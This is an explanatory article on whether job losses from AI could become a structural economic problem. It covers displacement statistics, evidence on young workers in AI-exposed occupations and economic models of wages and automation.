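# Job losses from AI as a structural economic problem, and the case for acting before they occur

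## What labour displacement is, and when it becomes structural

Labour displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, regardless of the worker's conduct. Economists use the term for jobs lost to imports, plant closures and machines. The current debate is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), which can now do a good part of the writing, programming and customer service done in offices. Some economists, company heads and lawmakers think AI could remove work faster than people can find other work, or permanently reduce demand for human work, and want governments to set up support before the losses come. Others think this fear rests on an old mistake in economics. Much of the evidence and most of the proposals come from the United States, where unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the dispute is about preparing for a risk.

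### Displacement, turnover and recessions

Most people who leave a job are not displaced. In November 2025 American employers hired 5.1 million people and 5.1 million left their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Of those who left, 3.2 million quit, and employers laid off or dismissed 1.7 million. Ten months later the bureau counted 5.4 million hires and 5.3 million departures. Turnover on this scale is ordinary in both good years and bad.

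Layoff totals do not isolate displacement either, because they include seasonal jobs that end on schedule and people fired for cause. Gresser (2026), in *U.S. layoffs are up for four consecutive years*, put the 2025 total at 21.2 million, up from 17.1 million in 2021 but slightly below the 2015 to 2019 average of 21.7 million.

The official American count of displaced workers is much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. About 7.4 million people did so between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, 66% were working again in January 2026, 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the labour force. Among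 those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The survey's list of reasons for job loss doesn't include technology, so it cannot show how many of the 7.4 million lost their jobs to AI.

This count misses jobs that are lost because firms stop hiring. If a firm stops recruiting junior staff because software does their work, it displaces nobody, but there are fewer jobs. The unemployment rate can also miss losses, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Associated Press's *November jobs report* (2026), yet unemployment fell. This happened because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

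In a recession, households and firms spend less and employers cut staff, but the jobs return when spending does. Economists call this cyclical unemployment, and a central bank can shorten it by lowering interest rates. Structural unemployment persists after spending recovers, either because the available jobs do not match the people looking for them or because demand for human work has fallen. In a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said that AI might raise unemployment during a productivity boom without creating slack, the idle capacity that extra spending would put to use. Lower interest rates might then not help the unemployed much without also raising inflation, and Cook thought education and workforce policy might suit the problem better. In *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Barr (2026), another governor,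 expected the Federal Reserve to have trouble telling the two kinds of unemployment apart as they happen.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the figures to the owner, and software may take over the invoices years before it can do the explaining. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) builds a widely used model on this idea. When machines take over tasks from people, the labour share falls, meaning the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Total demand for labour may fall or rise, because automation also makes output cheaper, and customers then buy more or spend the savings on something else. Firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement,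 and in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour.

The net effect of the first two forces within one occupation can be calculated. In a hypothetical translation trade, 100 full-time workers each work 2,000 hours a year. A document takes ten hours of labour at $30 an hour, and competition keeps the price at cost, so customers pay $300 per document. They order 20,000 documents a year. If AI takes over half the work at almost no cost, a document needs only five human hours and its price falls to $150.

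| Orders at the new price | Hours of human work | Translators employed |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 150,000 | 75 |
| 40,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 300,000 | 150 |

Employment in the trade stays the same if halving the price doubles the orders. Economists measure how strongly orders respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If orders are proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, and the price is proportional to the hours *h* that a document needs, then employment is proportional to *h* to the power 1 − ε. Saving hours therefore reduces employment when ε is below 1 and increases it when ε is above 1. The first row of the table corresponds to an ε of about 0.58 and the last to about 1.58.

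The example's assumptions favour the translators. If the AI costs $30 a document, the price falls only to $180, and orders must still double to keep 100 people employed. If the firms keep the saving, the price stays at $300, orders do not change and 50 translators lose their jobs. Cheaper output helps workers in an occupation only while people still do some of the work, so if AI can translate the whole document for $30, orders could rise tenfold without creating work for a single translator.

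This is also why AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up, does not measure job loss. Exposure is the same in every row of the table. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagreed most about the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

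### Why earlier machines did not end work

In the first row of the table, customers' annual spending on translation falls from $6 million to $4.5 million. They spend the other $1.5 million on something else, which somebody has to produce. The same thing happened in farming on a much larger scale. People do not eat twice as much bread when its price halves, so mechanisation shrank farm employment, and families spent what they saved on manufactured goods and services. Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a sceptic's guide from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, pointed out that most people worked on farms 150 years ago and that the decline of farm labour did not cause widespread unemployment.

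The "lump of labour" fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz accused those who predict mass unemployment from AI of this error. The firm invests in AI and has an interest in the answer, but the fallacy is real, and economists of every persuasion teach it. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz has added that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without the predicted job losses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the systems of 2012 recognised images and could not do office work. Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted the larger claims for AI, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him.

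People who cite the fallacy also conclude too much from it, because it shows that the amount of work can grow but not who will do the new work. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle and made thinking more valuable. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argued in *AI and the Economy* that AI increasingly replaces thinking itself, and that firms can copy it almost at once and run it without rest. RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, granted in *Myth* (2026) that reinstatement is the main reason mass technological unemployment never came, but expects this pattern to hold for perhaps another decade and then fail. That date is a guess, but reinstatement has already varied in strength. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

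### Two meanings of "structural"

People who call AI job loss structural may mean one of two things. The first is a slow and painful reallocation, in which enough jobs exist, or soon will, but they are in other places, need other skills or pay less, and some displaced workers never reach them. The second is a fall in demand for human work that remains after everyone has adjusted. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described an economy that grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. A lasting fall may not appear as unemployment, because wages may drop until employers find people worth hiring again, or workers may give up looking.

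Reallocation and a permanent shortage of jobs call for different policies. During reallocation, governments can pay people while they search, train them for employers who are hiring, and offer wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. These measures depend on there being jobs for workers to move into. If there are permanently too few jobs, training mostly changes who gets them, and the remaining options are to create work, share it among more people, or provide an income without it.

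*An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, by Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, proposes responses to both a lasting fall in demand for labour and the reallocation of workers to other jobs. If demand fell permanently, Sperling would create publicly funded jobs in care, teaching and counselling. For example, 20 million jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year. He would also consider shorter hours, but acknowledges an obstacle in the United States, where employers provide health insurance. An employer that needs 4,000 hours of work a week can employ 100 people for 40 hours or 125 for 32, but the second choice means insuring a quarter more people. For reallocation, he wants wage insurance and training open to every displaced worker, whatever the cause of the job loss.

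The two conditions look alike at first because both begin with people out of work. Sperling proposes starting with policies that governments can scale up or down as the difference becomes clear.

### The case for preparing in advance

The argument for acting before the losses occur has four steps. First, AI may displace workers faster than the rest of the economy can absorb them. Second, the losses are large, and some of the harm is a spillover, meaning that it falls on others, such as the worker's family, neighbours, local firms and taxpayers. Third, help that governments design afterwards comes too late. Fourth, governments can prepare support beforehand without knowing how bad the losses will get. Each step needs its own evidence, because someone can accept that displacement may be fast and still doubt that governments can design useful support in advance.

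The claim about speed has gained the most support among economists, who used to meet it with a scepticism "bordering on dismissiveness", in the words of Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers and an economist on leave at Anthropic, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them a few years.

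Acemoglu signed too, although he told Guggenheim that Amodei's forecast of losing 40 to 50% of entry-level positions within a couple of years was unrealistic. He was confident that AI could do 10% of jobs within ten years, and called the resulting disruption huge. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs. If employers cut a tenth of them evenly over a decade, they would displace 1.6 million people a year, on top of the 2.5 million or so a year in the latest official count. If they made the same cuts over two years, they would displace an extra 8 million people a year, bringing total displacement to about four times its present rate. Most of the disagreement is over which pace is closer to what will happen.

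SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found little evidence of significant job losses from AI so far, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that vacancies in AI-vulnerable fields were rising in October. Economists disagree about the long run. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, in which half expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains. But even if an economy creates as many jobs as it loses, millions of people can still end up worse off.

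Sperling cites research in which long-term unemployment scars people more deeply than almost anything except the death of a child or spouse. He also recalls the factory towns that collapsed after their plants closed, but he doubts that AI will repeat that pattern because he expects the job losses to be less concentrated. He thinks cities such as Boston may lose many technology jobs and remain economically sound. If he is right, the factory closures are a better guide to the harm AI could do to workers and families than to the harm it could do to whole communities.

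Korinek argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* suggests that the panic about jobs may be overdone, but still warns of a real risk that budgets and interest rates will respond too slowly. But forecasts of job losses have been wrong before. Ten years ago some experts predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by now, and a retraining scheme based on that prediction would have prepared for job losses that did not happen.

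Advocates of preparation reply that the support need not depend on a forecast. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, recommended frequent data on AI use and job changes, and work on an assistance programme for displaced workers that could grow as the effects appear. The July statement is vaguer. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed it but told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it set out no principle for governments to follow.

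There is also some evidence that early warning alone achieves little. About 45% of the long-tenured workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement survey had received written notice that their jobs would end, and they were no more likely than the others to be working again in January 2026. The comparison is rough because employers who give notice may differ from those who do not. For example, 58% of workers whose plant or company closed or moved had notice, compared with 32% of those who lost their jobs for lack of work. But the finding held within each of the survey's categories of job loss.

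## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs, 2022 to 2026

If employers are replacing people with AI, the first losses should appear in the occupations whose tasks AI does best. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought generative AI into general use, economists have compared employment in those occupations with employment elsewhere. American payroll records show that the gap between the two has changed little for most workers but has widened for people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of that widening AI has caused.

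### How economists rank jobs by exposure

Many of the studies use a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1 and two score 0.5, has an exposure of 0.5.

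The score measures what AI could do, and actual use lags far behind. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) put theoretical exposure in computing and mathematical occupations at 94%, but found that people were using Anthropic's model, Claude, for only 33% of the tasks. Their second measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work. A task gets full weight when Claude does it alone and half weight when Claude helps a person do it. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero. This measure is also incomplete, because it covers only one company's product.

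Neither measure predicts employment by itself. In *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, Lee (2026) pointed out that firms adopt AI where they expect the highest returns, and that labour shortages can lead them to invest in it. A link between AI use and employment can therefore reflect the effect of either one on the other.

Some forecasts of job loss are really exposure scores. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) multiplied ratings of AI's abilities by an assumed adoption curve, without using any data on observed job losses. They concluded that 93% of 236 office, legal, sales and healthcare occupations would face at least moderate risk in the San Francisco area by 2030, with judges near the top of the list. They also describe an earlier dispute in which Frey and Osborne rated 47% of American occupations at high risk of automation, while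 later researchers who looked at individual tasks put the share of jobs at 9 to 14% across rich countries.

### The payroll study

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou score and tracked employment in each group by age.

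Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists say that young employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the less exposed jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in those less exposed jobs.

Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the economists found no widespread displacement.

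The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. The gap between exposed and other occupations opened in hiring, so the missing jobs are mostly ones for which nobody was recruited. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude (automation) from those in which they mostly work with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Using Claude as a helper was not linked to falling employment.

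A firm short of money may cut hiring everywhere, and if such firms happen to employ many young programmers, a simple comparison would make the cuts look like an effect of AI. The economists therefore compared exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. This comparison produced the headline result of the first version, a relative fall of 13%, which became 16% with data to September 2025. In the 2026 revision, they improved the way they match job titles to occupations, and the within-firm estimates were more sensitive to such choices than the simple ones. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies with the sample, and the headline is now the simple gap. The headline figures of 13% and 19% therefore come from different methods. By the simple measure alone, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

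The size of the gap may also be particular to ADP's clients, who are larger than the average employer. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the payroll records but about 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2% was within the margin of error. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21% and 23%. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed employment of young workers growing faster in exposed jobs. The evidence for a gap is therefore good in private office work, but applying the 19% to the whole economy would be a mistake.

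### Studies that found little

The payroll study shows which occupations AI could affect, but not which employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has that information for Denmark. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. The paper tests whether the difference in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and those who did not changed after November 2022.

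Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had earned more before chatbots existed. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, total hours changed by no more than 2%, and the share of early-career workers changed by no more than a third of a percentage point.

Employment of young workers fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States. Their share of employment in the 11 occupations dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. Even if each of those workplaces had cut its young share by a full 0.33 points, adoption would explain about 0.14 points of the drop (0.43 × 0.33), which is less than a quarter.

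Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of firms that adopted chatbots with firms that did not is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause of the fall, but it has two limits. First, it misses anything that affects both groups. If employers stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, firms without chatbots may have frozen hiring too. Humlum and Vestergaard think spillovers between firms are small, partly because almost no worker in either group reported any effect on pay, but they list hiring freezes in anticipation of AI among the possible causes of the fall. Second, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work from start to finish, and the American gap has widened since then.

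The Budget Lab at Yale University tracked the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce. The researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should work in the jobs most at risk. After 33 months they found no discernible disruption. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that weak hiring was due more to economic conditions and government actions than to AI.

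A measure this broad would barely show the change that the payroll study found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes about 0.6% of all jobs.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, estimated how large a job loss a Budget Lab comparison of more and less exposed jobs could rule out. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4 to 6% of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated the comparison and found that it could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39%.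 This result depends on their assumption that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. If it holds, employers could have converted every hour saved into lost jobs and the comparison would still have shown no clear effect. Workers report saving 1.4 to 2.2% of all their hours, which would equal 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs in an economy of roughly 160 million.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since late 2022. They estimated that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A quarter of the workforce is about 40 million people, so roughly 400,000 of them could have become unemployed without a clear signal. Anthropic sells AI and has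 a stake in the answer, but the survey is public, so other researchers can check the result.

The study found no effect on unemployment but a possible effect on hiring. About 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate has been stable. The rate at which they start jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT appeared. The fall was only just statistically significant, and there was none among workers over 25. This is weak evidence of the same decline in hiring that appears in payroll records.

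### Rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in highly exposed occupations peaked that spring and then fell about equally for junior and senior roles. That timing fits interest rates better than AI as an explanation. An equal fall in advertisements can still hurt young workers more, because more of them are still looking for a job.

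Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained the weaker employment growth among young workers in AI-exposed jobs, using a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Exposed occupations had on average responded less than others. Builders, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates and hardly exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with or without an adjustment for interest rates. The measure may understate the effect of interest rates on office jobs because it is based on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods industries. Meng and Chen report that Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper, found a 12.4% fall in employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed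 up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

**Excess hiring in the pandemic.** Exposed work is mostly office work, which people could do from home, and it boomed in 2020. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) dates the decline of these jobs to before generative AI arrived. Payroll data also show an early decline. Young employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022 it had fallen 13 points, back to its level of 2018 and 2019. If firms were only correcting their earlier excess, the fall should have stopped about there, but it continued for another 17 points over more than three years. Hiring can undershoot after a boom, so this does not prove that AI is responsible, though the fall has lasted a long time for a correction.

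From 2022, a change in American tax law prevented firms from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This made developers more expensive to employ until Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in 2025. If the tax change explained the gap, leaving out software work should shrink it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change when they removed all computing occupations, and only a slightly smaller gap when they removed technology firms. Both results are also evidence against a slump in the technology industry as the sole cause.

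Remote work may make managers less willing to hire beginners, because they cannot train them in person. Using data from online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found that exposure predicted a falling share of young recruits. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams measured seniority differently, and it is still unclear how much of the link remote work explains.

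The payroll study is weakest at ruling out education as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and students who were at university in the pandemic may have learned less. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap halved to 9 points, which is only weakly statistically significant. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. That is plausible, but it means the data cannot show whether AI is replacing graduates' knowledge or something else is hurting graduates. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that poorer schooling is not the whole cause.

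*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies today's exposure ranking to the periods after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by 15 to 18% relative to older workers and other industries, compared with about 16% in the recent period. Generative AI chatbots did not exist then, so a fall of this size among young workers could come from an ordinary downturn and does not by itself point to AI. However, employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell after the earlier recessions, and this time it did not.

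The most direct way to separate AI's effect from other explanations is to compare states and firms by their use of AI, but the results conflict. In the payroll data, the fall in employment for the most exposed young workers is about 19% in the states that use Claude most and is smallest in the states that use it least. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring inside American firms that adopted generative AI. The Danish results conflict with these findings, as does a study that linked adoption of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from other firms in ways besides adoption. AI probably accounts for some of the missing hires, since the link with automation and the continued widening of the gap fit that explanation better than the alternatives, but nobody has shown how many.

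### How jobs can go missing while unemployment stays low

Suppose a town has 960 people in work and 40 unemployed, an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Ten office workers retire. Their firms would normally hire ten graduates to replace them, but use AI instead.

| What happens to the ten graduates | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hire them after all | 960 | 40 | 4.0% |
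| They search and find nothing | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| They go back to university and stop looking | 950 | 40 | 4.0% |
| They find shop work | 960 | 40 | 4.0% |

Only the second outcome raises the unemployment rate, so support that starts when unemployment rises would come too late, or not at all, for graduates in the other two outcomes. Surveys also assign unemployed people to the occupation they last held, and many people entering work have never held one. Massenkoff and McCrory gave this as a reason slower hiring might not appear as unemployment among exposed workers.

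Many young workers seem to have found less exposed work, in shops or similar jobs. Total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9% between November 2022 and June 2026, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. The 19% gap can therefore overstate the overall loss of jobs. If exposed and other jobs each employ 100 people, and five people move from the first group to the second, the groups then have 95 and 105 people. The measured gap is 9.5%, although everyone is still working. Those who moved may earn or learn less in their new jobs, which the gap does not measure.

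The jobs report of 4 December 2026 seemed to show both weak hiring and low unemployment across the whole economy. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, and the Labor Department removed 78,000 jobs from its September and October figures, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported. Yet the unemployment rate was half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 to 6.9 million. One reason is that the country now needs fewer new jobs to maintain full employment. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, that this was due to an ageing workforce and lower immigration.

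Economists disagree about whether the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) has begun to shrink. In the published figures, it fell by about a million over the past year. If those people had given up looking, the low unemployment rate would mask a large loss of work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks most of the fall is an artefact. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates each January but does not correct earlier months, so comparing November 2026 with November 2025 mixes two population counts. The bureau's experimental series, which corrects for this, shows that the labour force grew by 337,000, down from more than a million the year before. The share of prime-age adults in work also held steady in November, at 80.7%, which would be unlikely if large numbers of people were giving up. But that measure excludes people under 25,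 who make up most of the young workers in the payroll study.

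## Two economic models of lasting displacement

Payroll records can show that hiring has slowed, but not whether demand for human work could fall permanently. Economists use models to work out what a lasting fall would require. One model shows how wages could collapse while the economy grows quickly. Another shows how competing firms could lay off more people than is in their own interest, which would give even shareholders a reason to want a tax on automation.

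### Wages as machines take on harder tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up figures, for example, needs far less than walking over rough ground. At any time, machines can do every task up to a certain level of computing and none above it, and that level rises steadily. The economy needs all the tasks, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

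In their simulations, output per worker is 1 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²), with productivity set to 1. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of machinery per worker. The wage is output squared times (1 − Φ)². These formulas hold until Φ reaches K/(K + 1), after which output stays at K + 1 and the wage at 1. The table applies the formulas to an economy with four machines per worker.

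| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over the easy tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work becomes more valuable because it limits total output. As automation continues, the same workers crowd into fewer tasks, until human work is no scarcer than machine work. In the table this happens when 80% of tasks are automated, because four machines spread over 80% of the tasks and one worker spread over the other 20% both supply five units per task. From then on, a worker earns only what a machine earns. Everyone in this model still has a job, so the loss is entirely in pay.

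Having more machines delays the fall in wages. With ten machines per worker, labor stays scarce until machines can do 91% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, which in turn depends on whether machines can eventually do every human task.

If machines can never do some tasks, wages can rise forever, as long as automation is not too fast. With the values for saving and productivity that Korinek and Suh chose, capital can grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 9% a year, faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, machines take over tasks too fast for investment to keep human work scarce, and wages collapse even though some tasks remain for people. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share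 shrinks by 1% a year and wages grow at about the pace of the past century. The thresholds depend on the values they chose and are not forecasts.

If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and no amount of saving then protects wages. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years, and output then grows by 18% a year. They also simulated a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. In this case, wages collapse early and begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. During the first few years, a government could not tell whether the fall in wages was temporary or permanent.

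These results rule out the reinstatement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, because Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old small tasks. Someone who writes prompts for AI, for example, has to define a goal, write, read the result and judge it, all of which people did before. If they are right, machines that can do every small task can also do every new job. They do allow that workers could still do well. Society might keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or automated research might raise productivity so quickly that people could earn good wages even if they were paid only what a machine would cost for the same work. Scarce land or minerals would make things worse for workers. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of these resources, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years.

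Korinek and Suh also calculated what would happen in the 20-year scenario if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government would not intervene until year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced.

Nothing in this model makes automation inefficient. A single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so when its wages collapse, its income from capital more than makes up the loss. The result is worrying because real households own very unequal amounts of capital, but that is a reason to share the gains and not in itself a reason to stop automation.

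### Why firms may lay off too many people

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition makes firms automate more than is good for the firms themselves. Suppose ten identical firms each employ 1,000 people at $50,000 a year, and AI can do one person's work for $15,000 a year. Replacing a worker saves the firm $35,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so loses $35,000 a year. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. Because the ten firms sell at the same price and share sales equally, the firm that made the layoff loses only $1,750 of that, and its nine rivals lose the other $15,750.

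Fitting AI into the work also costs money. Each task is harder than the last, so the cost rises steadily from close to zero for the first task to $50,000 for the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating until this cost reaches $33,250, which is the saving minus its own lost sales, and by then it has automated 66.5% of tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $17,500 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

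The general result needs a few symbols:

- *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of AI per task, and *s* = *w* − *c* the saving.
- λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* of spending.
- *k* measures the friction of integrating AI, and *N* is the number of firms.

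If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the industry average is ᾱ, automation changes its profit per task by *s*α − ℓᾱ − (*k*/2)α². The firm's own share makes up 1/*N* of the average, so at the margin automation earns it *s*, loses it ℓ/*N* in sales and adds *k*α in friction costs. Its most profitable share is therefore α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If all the firms change their shares together, the average changes by the same amount, so the marginal loss in sales is the full ℓ and the most profitable share is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. Firms that decide separately therefore each automate ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* more of their tasks than would be most profitable for them together.

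With money measured in units of one wage, the example has *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *k* = 1 and *N* = 10. This gives *s* = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35, so firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, 31.5 percentage points more than the joint optimum of 35%. Each firm gains about $0.6 million a year compared with no automation, but would have gained $3.1 million if all ten had stopped at 35%. Workers lose as well, because each firm cuts 315 more jobs than it would have at 35%.

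Competition widens the gap: with the same numbers, a monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two firms would automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would automate close to 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries, such as software services or customer support, rather than among the technology giants.

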